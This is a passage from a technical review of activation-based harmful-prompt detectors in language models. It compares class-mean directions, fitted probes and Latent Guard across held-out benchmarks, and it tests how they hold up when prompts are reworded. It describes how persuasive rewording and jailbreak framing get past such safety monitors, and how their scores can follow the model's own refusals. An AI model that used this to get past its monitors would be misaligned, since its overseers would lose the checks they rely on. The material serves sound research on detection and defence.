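| Hard three | Distance to class means | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
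| Hard three | Fitted boundary | 2.80 | 0.85 | 0.31 |

Someone running a detector on new prompts needs a large held-out separation, and class means and fitted boundaries are much closer on that measure than on the ratio of held-out to training separation. Over all seven benchmarks, both have a held-out separation of about 1.17. On the hard three, class means reach 0.95 or 0.96 and the fitted boundary reaches 0.85, a difference of about 12%. The ratio for class means on those three is about three times as high, mainly because the fitted boundary starts from a separation of 2.80 on its training prompts. A readout with a separation of 0.1 both in training and on the new benchmark would have a perfect ratio of 1 but be nearly useless.

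Part of that high starting point is ordinary overfitting. An activation from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, but the whole collection has only about 2,900 prompts, so a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling of the training prompts, including a random one. The penalty on large weights only partly prevents this. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) describes how the optimiser finds a direction along which the noise in the training examples happens to cancel, so they cluster more tightly than new examples from the same source.

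Sim and Park's own figures allow an estimate of the size of this effect. In a separate analysis, they report the fitted boundary's separation on new prompts from familiar benchmarks, using a scale larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$. After conversion, the held-out figure from that analysis is also 0.85, so the two sets of figures are consistent.

| Prompts scored by the fitted boundary | Separation |
|---|---|
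| Training prompts | 2.80 |
| New prompts, all seven benchmarks familiar | 1.54 |
| New prompts, hard three only, still familiar | 1.07 |
| Hard three, held out | 0.85 |

Most of the drop in separation occurs on benchmarks the detector was trained on. Separation falls from 2.80 on training prompts to 1.54 on new prompts from the same benchmarks, and to 1.07 when the test is restricted to the harder benchmarks. Holding a benchmark out of training lowers it only a little further, to 0.85. The exact shares are uncertain because the rows don't use identical training sets, and the rows for familiar benchmarks pool benchmarks that the last row keeps separate. Still, attributing the whole ratio of 0.31 to benchmark shift would greatly exaggerate its effect.

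The ratios above 1 for class means may reflect pooling rather than robustness, because the training figure pools six benchmarks and the held-out figure covers one. For example, suppose harmful and harmless scores are 2 apart with a spread of 1 on each of two benchmarks, but all scores on the second are 3 higher. Each benchmark alone has $S=1.41$. Pooling them widens the spread within each class and lowers $S$ to 0.78. The ratio would be 1.8 even though the detector works equally well on both benchmarks. A fitted boundary can learn to ignore such offsets among its training benchmarks, but class means can't, so pooling probably raises the class-mean ratios more.

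### Other comparisons of the two readouts

Bajwa and Poesio compared class means with logistic regression on unfamiliar data too, for three other properties of a conversation: deception, high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one layer per property. Logistic regression had a higher AUROC than the best class-mean probe for deception (0.722 against 0.696) and high stakes (0.774 against 0.737). Class means did better for sycophancy, at 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers by class-mean performance, which should have helped class means slightly.

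The winning logistic regressions averaged over tokens. With only the last token, as in Sim and Park's study, logistic regression fell to 0.571 for deception while class means scored 0.696, and for high stakes the two were practically equal at 0.69. So the class-mean advantage may be limited to detectors that read a single token. None of the three tests concerns harmful prompts, but they show that the result doesn't extend to every kind of probe.

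Class means also do poorly on reworded prompts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Latent Guard, the cosine-similarity version of the class-mean readout by Zhao and colleagues, on such prompts. A classifier using only weighted word counts ranked harm better than Latent Guard in all 15 models, while fitted probes did about as well as classifiers on sentence embeddings. A detector that is stable on a new benchmark may still be unstable under rewording, and may score no better than a text-only classifier.

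### Labels that depend on the answer

No detector in the LOBO table exceeds 0.767 on BeaverTails, where the four methods are within 0.034 of one another. One possible reason is that BeaverTails labels question-answer pairs, and Sim and Park don't describe how they turned these labels into labels for prompts. If they kept the pair's label, even a detector that judged every question correctly would lose points.

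A hypothetical example shows how far this could lower the maximum AUROC. Suppose there are 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, and the answer reverses the label for 20 in each group. A detector that judges every question perfectly gives a score of 1 to 80 of the question-answer pairs labelled unsafe and 20 of those labelled safe, and a score of 0 to the rest. When each unsafe pair is compared with each safe pair, the detector ranks 64% of the comparisons correctly and ties on 32%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.80. A better readout could raise that figure only by predicting the answers.

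PKU-SafeRLHF also consists of answers that annotators judged, yet the detectors reach about 0.90 there. Either Sim and Park labelled the two collections differently, or PKU-SafeRLHF has fewer conflicting labels, or BeaverTails is hard for an unrelated reason. Labelling a few hundred BeaverTails questions without seeing the answers could settle this. Until then, the fitted boundary's 0.034 lead on BeaverTails is weak evidence that it detects harmful prompts better, and the low scores there are weak evidence that detectors fail to generalise.

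### Held-out XSTest and trigger words

If probes only learned trigger words, they should fail most clearly on XSTest, because alarming words appear in both its safe and unsafe prompts. A probe that only counted those words would score both kinds of prompt similarly, giving an AUROC near 0.5. With XSTest held out, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.975 to 0.996, and the best single layer reached 0.975.

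So these probes use more than trigger words. Wang and colleagues' probes raised many false alarms on XSTest, but those were counted at a fixed threshold, which doesn't test how well the probes rank prompts. The training data also differ. Wang and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, where alarming words are rare. Sim and Park's training benchmarks include JailbreakBench, which has harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, and WildJailbreak, which has adversarial rewrites of both harmful and harmless requests. Trigger words predict the label less well in such data, so a probe trained on it is more likely to use other features.

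The near-perfect score on XSTest may not come from detecting harm. Sim and Park read activations at the last token of the template, just before the answer, and Mishra and colleagues found that scores from this position follow each model's own decision to refuse. If a model refuses XSTest's harmful prompts and answers its harmless ones, a probe that tracks refusal would have an excellent AUROC. The two kinds of prompt may also be easier to tell apart than they look, because the harmful prompt in a pair often names a person or some other real target. Mishra and colleagues cite a test by Schwarz (2026) in which activation probes had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.69 on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. A word-count classifier trained on the other six benchmarks and tested on XSTest would show how much of the near-perfect score requires activations.

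## Whether different data and read positions give the same harm direction

Harm detectors seem to find one of many usable directions in a language model's activations, rather than a single direction that represents harm. A direction learned from one benchmark can therefore work on another, even if training on the second would have produced a different direction. Llorente-Saguer learned directions from AdvBench and Alpaca alone, and they also ranked harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench well, with AUROCs of about 0.96. He also found that the direction changes with the read position and sometimes with the model variant, and other studies found that it changes with the source of the prompts.

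### Directions learned from AdvBench and Alpaca

Llorente-Saguer tested three variants of four small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and an abliterated one, which is an instruction-tuned model with its weights edited to remove the direction that triggers refusals. Base models have no chat template, so in the main tests he fed all 12 models the bare prompt and took the maximum of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens.

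He compared the class-mean direction with one optimised for ranking. The optimiser starts from the class-mean direction and adjusts a unit vector $w$ to increase

$$\hat U(w)=\frac{1}{n_H n_S}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top(h_i-h_j)}}$$

The sum runs over all 10,000 pairs of a harmful prompt $i$ and a harmless prompt $j$, with 100 prompts in each class. A pair contributes nearly 1 if the harmful prompt scores far higher and nearly 0 if it scores far lower, so $\hat U$ is a smooth version of AUROC. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the 12 models.

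| Harmful prompts | Class means, against Alpaca | Optimised, against Alpaca | Class means, against XSTest | Optimised, against XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (new prompts) | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.951 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.975 |

Against Alpaca, the optimised direction loses about 0.031 between AdvBench and HarmBench, and class means lose about 0.039. This contradicts Sim and Park's finding that class means lose less, but it is a weak counterexample because the optimised direction is on average only 9° from the class-means direction, much closer than an ordinary fitted boundary would be.

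The final full stops that distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca are missing from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, so a detector that relied on them would have labelled both collections harmless. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before fitting anything but doesn't report results with it left in, so it is unclear how much this step contributed to the good transfer.

Other differences between the sources remain. Even a random direction had an average AUROC of about 0.64, and 0.74 on one model, although choosing its sign on the test data inflates these figures. Prompt length, which the study does not control for, may be one reason. Adding tokens can raise the maximum of a coordinate but never lower it, so longer prompts tend to have larger maximums across coordinates.

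### Why nearly perpendicular directions can both classify well

The angle $\theta$ between two directions $u$ and $v$ comes from their cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For $u=(3,1)$ and $v=(0,1)$, the dot product is 1 and the lengths are 3.16 and 1, so the cosine is 0.32 and the angle is about 72°. In a space with a thousand dimensions, two directions 72° apart are closer than random directions would typically be, because random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. In Llorente-Saguer's study, random directions were on average 88° from the class-mean direction.

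What matters for detection is how much of the difference between the classes remains along the direction. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the class averages on the new prompts. A direction at angle $\theta$ to $\Delta$ keeps a gap of $\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

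where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. At 73° the direction keeps 29% of the gap. If the class averages are 10 spreads apart, AUROC drops only from practically 1 to 0.98. If they are 2 spreads apart, it drops from 0.92 to 0.66. The same angle can therefore be nearly harmless or very costly.

### Two read positions

On the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared harm directions from two ways of reading activations on the same 200 training prompts inside the chat template. One took the maximum of each coordinate over the prompt, and the other took the activations at the last token of the template. He then tested each direction on the activations read the other way.

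| Model | Angle | Maximum direction on last-token activations | Last-token direction on maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78° | 0.966 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 72° | 0.975 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77° | 0.996 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 63° | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| Mean | 73° | 0.983 | 0.940 |

Each direction averages about 0.99 on its own activations. The two directions are 73° apart, yet they can be swapped for ranking with some loss in one column. The first was optimised and the second was computed from class means, but optimising usually adds only 9°, so it can't explain the 73° angle.

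A different readout can also produce a very different direction from the same activations. Llorente-Saguer tested a detector that scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and a learned direction. That direction is about 73° from the class-mean direction because it points roughly towards the average harmless activation, while the class-mean direction runs from the harmless average to the harmful one. In layers 2 to 20 of the Qwen2.5 models, the angle-based detector had an AUROC above 0.95, while both projection-based detectors fell below 0.80.

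None of this identifies the direction that the model uses to recognise harm, because that requires changing the activations and observing how the model behaves. Zhao and colleagues took directions from different token positions and added them to the activations on harmless instructions. The direction from the last token of the user's message did the most to make Qwen2 and Llama 3 treat those instructions as harmful.

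### What happens when a direction is removed

Projecting out a direction $w$ of length 1 means replacing each activation $h$ with $h-(w^\top h)\,w$, which sets every prompt's score along $w$ to zero. Llorente-Saguer projected the last-token direction out of the max-pooled activations and fitted a new detector. AUROC changed by between −0.010 and +0.020. This confirms that the max-pooled detector doesn't need the last-token direction. The 73° angle between the two detectors' directions already implied this, because projecting out one leaves 96% of the length of the other.

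He also removed the class-mean direction from the activations used to compute it, then optimised a new direction on what was left. AUROC fell to an average of 0.598 on max-pooled bare prompts and 0.780 on the last token of the template. (Two tables report different results for the same test on Llama's last token, 0.813 and 0.601, so the 0.780 average is uncertain.) He concludes that, for each way of reading the prompts, the harm signal is concentrated along one direction.

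The test can't support that conclusion, because removing the difference between the class means leaves the harmful and harmless training prompts with the same average in every remaining direction. Suppose harm raises two independent, perpendicular coordinates by 2 each, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Either coordinate alone then has an AUROC of 0.998. The class-mean direction is the diagonal between them, and removing it leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, which averages zero for both harmful and harmless prompts. A refitted linear detector therefore performs at chance, even though the signal lay along two directions. Any AUROC above chance after such a removal must come from differences in the shape of the two distributions or from test averages that differ from the training averages. Sampling noise makes these averages differ slightly, and HarmBench, JailbreakBench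 and XSTest, which are only in the test data, can make them differ systematically.

### From a base model to its tuned variants

A developer may want to keep using a detector after training the model further. Llorente-Saguer tested this by applying the base model's class-mean direction to the instruction-tuned variant at the same layer. The table compares that direction with one learned from the tuned model.

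| Family | Angle | AUROC, own direction | AUROC, base direction | TPR at 1% FPR, own | TPR at 1% FPR, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 75.1% | 17.5% |

The old direction remains useful in three families, and in larger Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters the AUROC loss was at most 0.008. In Gemma-3 the old direction still ranks most pairs of harmful and harmless prompts correctly, but it catches fewer than a quarter as many harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Applying the tuned model's direction to the base model works equally badly, with a TPR of 17.9%. It is unknown why Gemma-3 differs. Refitting after each round of training is an easy precaution, since 100 prompts per class are enough to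 learn a good direction for any of these models.

Removing refusal from a model's weights has much less effect. Llorente-Saguer reports that AUROC differs by at most 0.003 between abliterated and instruction-tuned models, but his full results show differences of 0.007 for Qwen2.5 and 0.005 for Qwen3.5, which are still small.

### Similar AUROC, different recall

The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few highest-scoring harmless prompts, which hardly affect AUROC. Suppose 15 of 1,000 harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 985 score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.985, but a threshold that allows only ten false positives detects none of the harmful prompts.

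Llorente-Saguer compared his detectors with Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard and with three large text classifiers.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text classifier | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, text classifier | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Class means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle-based detector | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
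| ShieldGemma, text classifier | 0.939 | 30.4% |

AUROC and recall (TPR) rank the seven detectors in the same order here, but a range of only 0.06 in AUROC corresponds to a range of 69 points in recall. AUROC also understates the effect of changing the benchmark. With Alpaca as the safe set, the optimised direction caught 86.7% of AdvBench but only 59.6% of HarmBench and 65.0% of JailbreakBench. These recalls are rough estimates, because with 500 Alpaca prompts the threshold depends on only the five or so highest-scoring ones. Even with XSTest's 250 safe prompts added, the 95% confidence interval for one Qwen2.5 variant's recall over all three harmful collections runs from 45.5% to 84.0%.

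Probes with similar AUROC can also differ in recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Without an added instruction, David and Fomin's probes had an AUROC on the held-out AdvBench prompts of 0.983 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.980 for Gemma-4-12B, but at a 1% false-positive rate they caught 77.7% on Llama and 21.0% on Gemma. On Llama, recall was 28 points higher with the instruction that named malice than with the one that used the labels "A" and "B", although their AUROC was similar.

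### Directions from different sources of prompts

David and Fomin also directly compared the class-mean directions of several sources of malicious prompts. On Gemma-4-12B, the average cosine between these directions was 0.18, or about 80°. They then averaged the directions from all sources but one and used the result to rank the remaining source's malicious prompts against a shared pool of benign ones, which gave an AUROC of only 0.74.

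Adding a short text after the user's message and reading the last token of that text raised the AUROC to about 0.93, whatever the text was. With the classification instructions, the cosine between the sources' directions rose to 0.90, an angle of about 26°. The benign and malicious prompts did not change, so the disagreement between sources depends partly on where the probe reads. On Llama and Qwen, the class-mean direction already transferred well without any added text.

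These figures are also relevant to the choice of readout. The right-hand column shows the average of the per-dataset results for David and Fomin's logistic regression, again without added text.

| Model | Class-mean direction | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The two columns may weight the sources slightly differently, but a difference of 0.18 on Gemma is too large to dismiss. Class means seem to do well on new sources when the sources give roughly similar directions. If the directions differ too much, their average is a poor compromise, while logistic regression can search for a direction that works for all the sources. Several of these sources contain prompt injections, which probably makes their directions less similar.

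Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each category of harm and found that these directions also differ, more so in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in older models. A different mix of topics could therefore change the class-mean direction even if the prompts' style stayed the same.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found a similar pattern in conversations. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three automated attack methods that spread a harmful request over several messages. For each method, they computed a class-mean direction from the last user message, starting from JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals on matched topics. They tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from WildJailbreak, chosen to be unlike the training goals.

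The directions from different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity, and one was nearly perpendicular to the other two. Transfer between methods was still moderate, though usually weaker than within a method. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as they went on, and removing the earlier messages generally lowered AUROC. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that harm occupies a shared region containing several directions. The measurements also fit a simpler account, in which each direction mixes some harm signal with the style of one attack method.

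Their harmful and harmless test goals also differ in form. By a count of the published lists, 47 of the 50 harmless goals end in a question mark, compared with 10 of the 50 harmful ones, so labeling a goal harmful unless it ends in a question mark would be right for 87 of the 100. The methods rewrite the goals into conversations, which may remove this difference, but the difference could still affect the tests that present a goal alone.

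### Why transfer succeeds in one study and fails in another

Wang and colleagues' probes detected 0.0% to 30.5% of HarmBench, while Llorente-Saguer's optimised direction reached an AUROC of 0.961 on it. Several differences between the studies could explain these results.

| Difference | Llorente-Saguer | Wang and colleagues | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Ranking | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | Explains part of the clash at most |
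| Harmful training prompts | Commands | Mostly questions | Likely cause, but an inference |
| Read position | Maximum over tokens, with last token as a check | Last token | Tested, and unlikely to be the main cause |
| Layer | Chosen on separate prompts | Last, with first and middle as checks | Tested, with little effect |
| Final punctuation | Removed | No removal mentioned | Untested effect on probes |

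The two measures are less comparable than they look. If a detector flags a share $t$ of harmful prompts and a share $f$ of harmless ones, its AUROC can lie anywhere in the range

$$t(1-f)\;\le\;\mathrm{AUROC}\;\le\;1-f(1-t)$$

One of Wang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B probes flagged 0.5% of HarmBench prompts and 4.8% of the harmless Dolly prompts. Those rates allow an AUROC anywhere from 0.005 to 0.95, so near-zero accuracy on HarmBench doesn't prove that the probe ranked the prompts badly. But the upper limits for the 14 probes run from 0.83 to 0.95, all below 0.961. Even at these limits, a misplaced threshold can't explain the whole disagreement unless Dolly is much harder to tell from HarmBench than Alpaca is.

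Reading the last token isn't enough to cause the failure either. Llorente-Saguer read the last token of the bare prompt in the four instruction-tuned models and still got an average AUROC of 0.972, even though more than half of the harmful prompts in that test came from AdvBench.

That leaves the training data as the most likely cause. Llorente-Saguer trained detectors on one collection of harmful commands and tested them on two others, and Fomin's results suggest that AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in activation space. Wang and colleagues trained on harmful questions and tested on harmful commands, with ordinary commands as the harmless class. Nobody has yet changed only the data. The most useful test would be to apply Llorente-Saguer's direction to harmful questions, since none of his three harmful collections consists of questions.

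Punctuation may have added to Wang and colleagues' problem. A probe that reads the last token is especially likely to be affected, because that token can be a punctuation mark. Thirteen of their 14 probes caught a larger share of AdvBench, where Llorente-Saguer found final full stops, than of HarmBench, where he found none. This is only weak evidence, because the two collections differ in other ways and the two studies may have used different copies of AdvBench.

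XSTest's harmless questions contain alarming words, which should make them harder to tell from harmful prompts than Alpaca's instructions are. Three of the four comparison detectors did perform worse with XSTest as the harmless set. ShieldGemma's AUROC on HarmBench, for example, fell from 0.990 against Alpaca to 0.816 against XSTest. But the AUROC of Llorente-Saguer's optimised direction rose from 0.961 to 0.979.

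Llorente-Saguer's direction may classify the XSTest questions as harmless because of their content, or because they don't look like AdvBench commands. In the second case, the difference in form helps the detector. The question form would hurt a probe trained on harmful questions, which fits the many false alarms Wang and colleagues report on XSTest. Llorente-Saguer also lists no XSTest prompts with final punctuation to remove, although many are questions. If his procedure missed the question marks, they could have made these prompts easier to recognise.

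The explanation by form is still an inference. Sim and Park's detectors separated XSTest's harmful prompts from its harmless ones almost perfectly, so activations can support that distinction when the training data are broader. Scoring XSTest's harmful questions with Llorente-Saguer's direction would show whether it can make the distinction too. If it relies on form, many of those questions should also score low.

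## Rewording the prompt while keeping its intent

Swapping one benchmark for another changes both the content and the form of the requests, so it can't show whether a detector would recognise the same request in other words. Rewording tests compare two versions of one request. In the broadest such test, by Mishra and colleagues, detectors that were almost perfect on familiar prompts did much worse on reworded ones. The output of the detectors that caught most harm largely followed whether the model refused. Activations carry information about harm beyond whether the model refuses, but text-only classifiers often do about as well.

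### Harm and refusal at two read positions

Latent Guard, the main detector in this work, relies on a claim by Zhao and colleagues that the activation on the last token of the user's message mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the activation on the last template token mainly reflects whether the model will refuse.

Their evidence comes from harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At each token position, they computed two separate averages, one of the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the mismatched requests. At the last user token, these mostly lay closer to the average that matched the request's harmfulness, but at the last template token they lay closer to the average that matched the model's response.

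An experiment by Zhao and colleagues also supports the distinction. They added directions to the activations on harmless instructions and followed each instruction with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, so that "No" was both the correct answer and a typical way to refuse. Adding the direction from the last user token pushed the answer towards "yes", while adding the one from the last template token still produced "No". This is better evidence of two different signals than an angle between directions, such as the 73° that Llorente-Saguer measured between two ways of reading a prompt.

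Another of their experiments is less convincing. When they removed the template tokens after the user's message, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggested that refusal forms in those tokens. But Mishra and colleagues removed the template from 18 models and found that the replies mostly became incoherent. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of those replies that actually complied fell from 88% to 10%, so the number of compliant replies fell from about 34 to about 23.

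Latent Guard reads the last user token and averages the cosine score over all layers:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\Big[\cos(h^l,\mu_H^l)-\cos(h^l,\mu_S^l)\Big]$$

Latent Guard flags a prompt if $s(x)\ge 0$. The original recipe takes $\mu_H$ from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and $\mu_S$ from 100 harmless ones that it answered. Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 across several jailbreak methods. They also found that training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harm signal. If both results held generally, Latent Guard could catch harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.

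### The reworded prompts

Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 instruction-tuned models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 detectors, 19 at each of two read positions. The detectors included Latent Guard, logistic regressions, small neural networks and four directions built to detect refusal. On new prompts from the training sources, every activation-based harm detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.998.

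The reworded set has 2,248 prompts, each phrased so that it looks more like the opposite class.

| Change to the prompt | Label | Prompts | Refused by the median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question form, slang, technical terms, dialect or misspellings | Harmful | 662 | 65% |
| An argument that makes the request seem legitimate | Harmful | 750 | 5% |
| Jailbreak framing | Harmful | 300 | 24% |
| Jailbreak framing | Harmless | 300 | 4% |
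| One or two violent- or criminal-sounding words | Harmless | 236 | 4% |

The median model refused 94% of new harmful prompts from the training sources. Those prompts contained different requests from the reworded ones, so the gap between 94% and the 5% for persuasion doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. Over the whole reworded set, the median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

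### Comparing a detector with the model's refusals

A model's refusals already serve as a harm detector, so a separate detector is useful only if it catches more harmful prompts without raising more false alarms. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

Suppose a model refuses 32 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones. A detector whose threshold also lets it flag 5 harmless prompts catches 30 of the 32 harmful prompts that the model refused and 14 of the 68 that it answered. It catches 44 in total, a gain of 12 points. In general the gain is

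$$\Delta=-\pi(1-h_{\text{ref}})+(1-\pi)\,h_{\text{ans}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{ans}}$ are the shares that the detector catches among refused and answered harmful prompts. In the example the first term is −0.02 and the second is 0.14. Any gain must come from harmful prompts that the model seemed to answer, so its value depends on what those answers contain.

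### Testing whether a score follows one model's refusals

Detectors usually flag the requests a model refuses more often than those it answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found this for both text classifiers and activation-based monitors, with ratios from 1.1 to 6.4 according to Mishra and colleagues. Karne attributes much of the pattern to explicitness, because models and monitors both treat requests as more harmful when the harm is stated openly. So the pattern alone can't show that a detector detects the model's decision, and Llama Guard 3 shows the same pattern without access to the other model's activations.

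Mishra and colleagues got around this by comparing pairs of models on the prompts where one refuses and the other answers. For models $A$ and $B$, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which $A$'s score predicts $A$'s own refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for $B$. The disagreement statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

Here is an invented example with four prompts.

| Prompt | Model that refuses | A's score | B's score, if shared with A | B's score, if it follows B |
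|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

$A$'s score ranks 3 of the 4 pairs in line with $A$'s refusals, so $\pi_{AB}=0.75$. If $B$'s detector gives the same scores, it ranks 3 of the 4 pairs wrong for $B$, so $\pi_{BA}=0.25$ and $\Pi=0$. If $B$'s detector instead gives the scores in the last column, $\pi_{BA}$ is also 0.75 and $\Pi=0.5$. A score based only on the prompt's text always gives $\Pi=0$, even if it closely tracks what models generally refuse.

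For comparison, the probability that a model's first answer token begins a refusal gave $\Pi=0.49$ on the reworded prompts. A low $\Pi$ doesn't prove that a detector measures harm, because refusal tendencies shared by all the models would also cancel out.

### At the end of the user's message

All 19 detectors that read activations at the last user token had $\Pi$ between 0.05 and 0.15 on the reworded prompts. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that activations at that token depend little on whether the particular model refuses. But Latent Guard is still not a good detector. With the original 200 training prompts, its median AUROC was 0.62, and it caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models.

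The next table shows detectors trained on 2,000 prompts per class, alongside three references that Mishra and colleagues did not train. TF-IDF counts words, giving less weight to those found in many texts. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability.

| Detector | Input | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24.1% |
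| Logistic regression | Activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Activations | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Jev | Text | 0.90 | 66.8% |
| The model's own refusals | | | 32.1% |

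TF-IDF beat the original Latent Guard in every model. It had 20 times as much training data, but that isn't the main reason for its lead, because giving Latent Guard the same amount raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The fitted probes beat TF-IDF but not the sentence embeddings. Jev's result shows that the reworded text still contains much more information about harm than any of the probes used, although TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's size or training data.

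An additional experiment separates two reasons why Latent Guard did badly. Projecting onto the class-mean direction at one layer, instead of averaging cosine scores over all layers, raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.741. Replacing the class-mean direction with a learned one raised it further to 0.806. More than half the deficit therefore comes from how Latent Guard turns activations into a score, and the rest from relying on class means. On reworded prompts, a fitted boundary has a clear advantage that Sim and Park did not find on average over held-out benchmarks. With the original 200 prompts, however, the learned direction was almost identical to the class-mean direction, so this advantage requires plenty of data.

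Word counts (TF-IDF) can match a class-mean readout of activations on held-out datasets too. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, held out each of 11 datasets in turn on Llama-3.2-1B, and both methods averaged an AUROC of 0.728. On the seven safety datasets among them, the class-mean readout averaged 0.72 and TF-IDF 0.69, so most of the readout's performance there was available from the words.

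The choice of threshold may explain why Latent Guard looked more robust originally. Mishra and colleagues also tried setting thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, of which the median model refuses about 1%. With these thresholds, the logistic-regression probe flagged 72% of the persuasive and 79% of the jailbreak-framed harmful prompts that the model had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, while the model refused 4.5% of them.

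### Just before the answer

When Latent Guard reads the last template token instead, its median AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.779 with the same 200 training prompts. It catches a median of 43.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 32.1% for the models' refusals. The gap between those medians overstates the typical difference, because the median gain within a model is 7.4 percentage points. Latent Guard beats the refusals in 12 models, and the result is too close to call in the other three.

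But the score now tracks the model's decision. Its $\Pi$ was 0.42, close to the 0.49 of the first-token refusal probability, and the four directions built to detect refusal detected about as many harmful prompts (40% to 45%). Of the 38 detectors, every one with $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 outperformed the model's refusals, and none with $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less did so reliably.

The logistic-regression probe at this position got worse with more training data, whereas a probe that measured harm itself should improve with more harm labels. It went from 8.2 points above the model's refusals with 100 prompts per class to 2.5 points below with 2,000, while its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12. In the early layers, the template-token score is as independent of the refusal decision as the score at the last user token. Dependence on the refusal decision and the gain in detection both appear about halfway through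 the model, and no layer combined independence with better detection.

The apparent gain also depends on the method used to identify refusals. Mishra and colleagues identified them by searching each reply for stock phrases. They then had a language model check 135 replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful prompts. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Much of Latent Guard's apparent advantage may therefore come from refusals and half-refusals that the phrase search missed.

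The researchers read the openings of 12 replies in which the model seemed to answer a prompt that Latent Guard had flagged. Three or four complied outright, but this sample is too small to estimate how often the detector catches real compliance. Still, a jailbreak that makes the model willing to answer will often also lower a score read at the last template token, which makes that token a poor place for a detector meant to back up the model's refusals.

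### Which rewordings did most damage

For each kind of rewording, Mishra and colleagues measured the AUROC of the original requests against a fixed set of prompts from the opposite class, then replaced the originals with their reworded versions and measured it again. The difference shows how much the rewording hurts detection.

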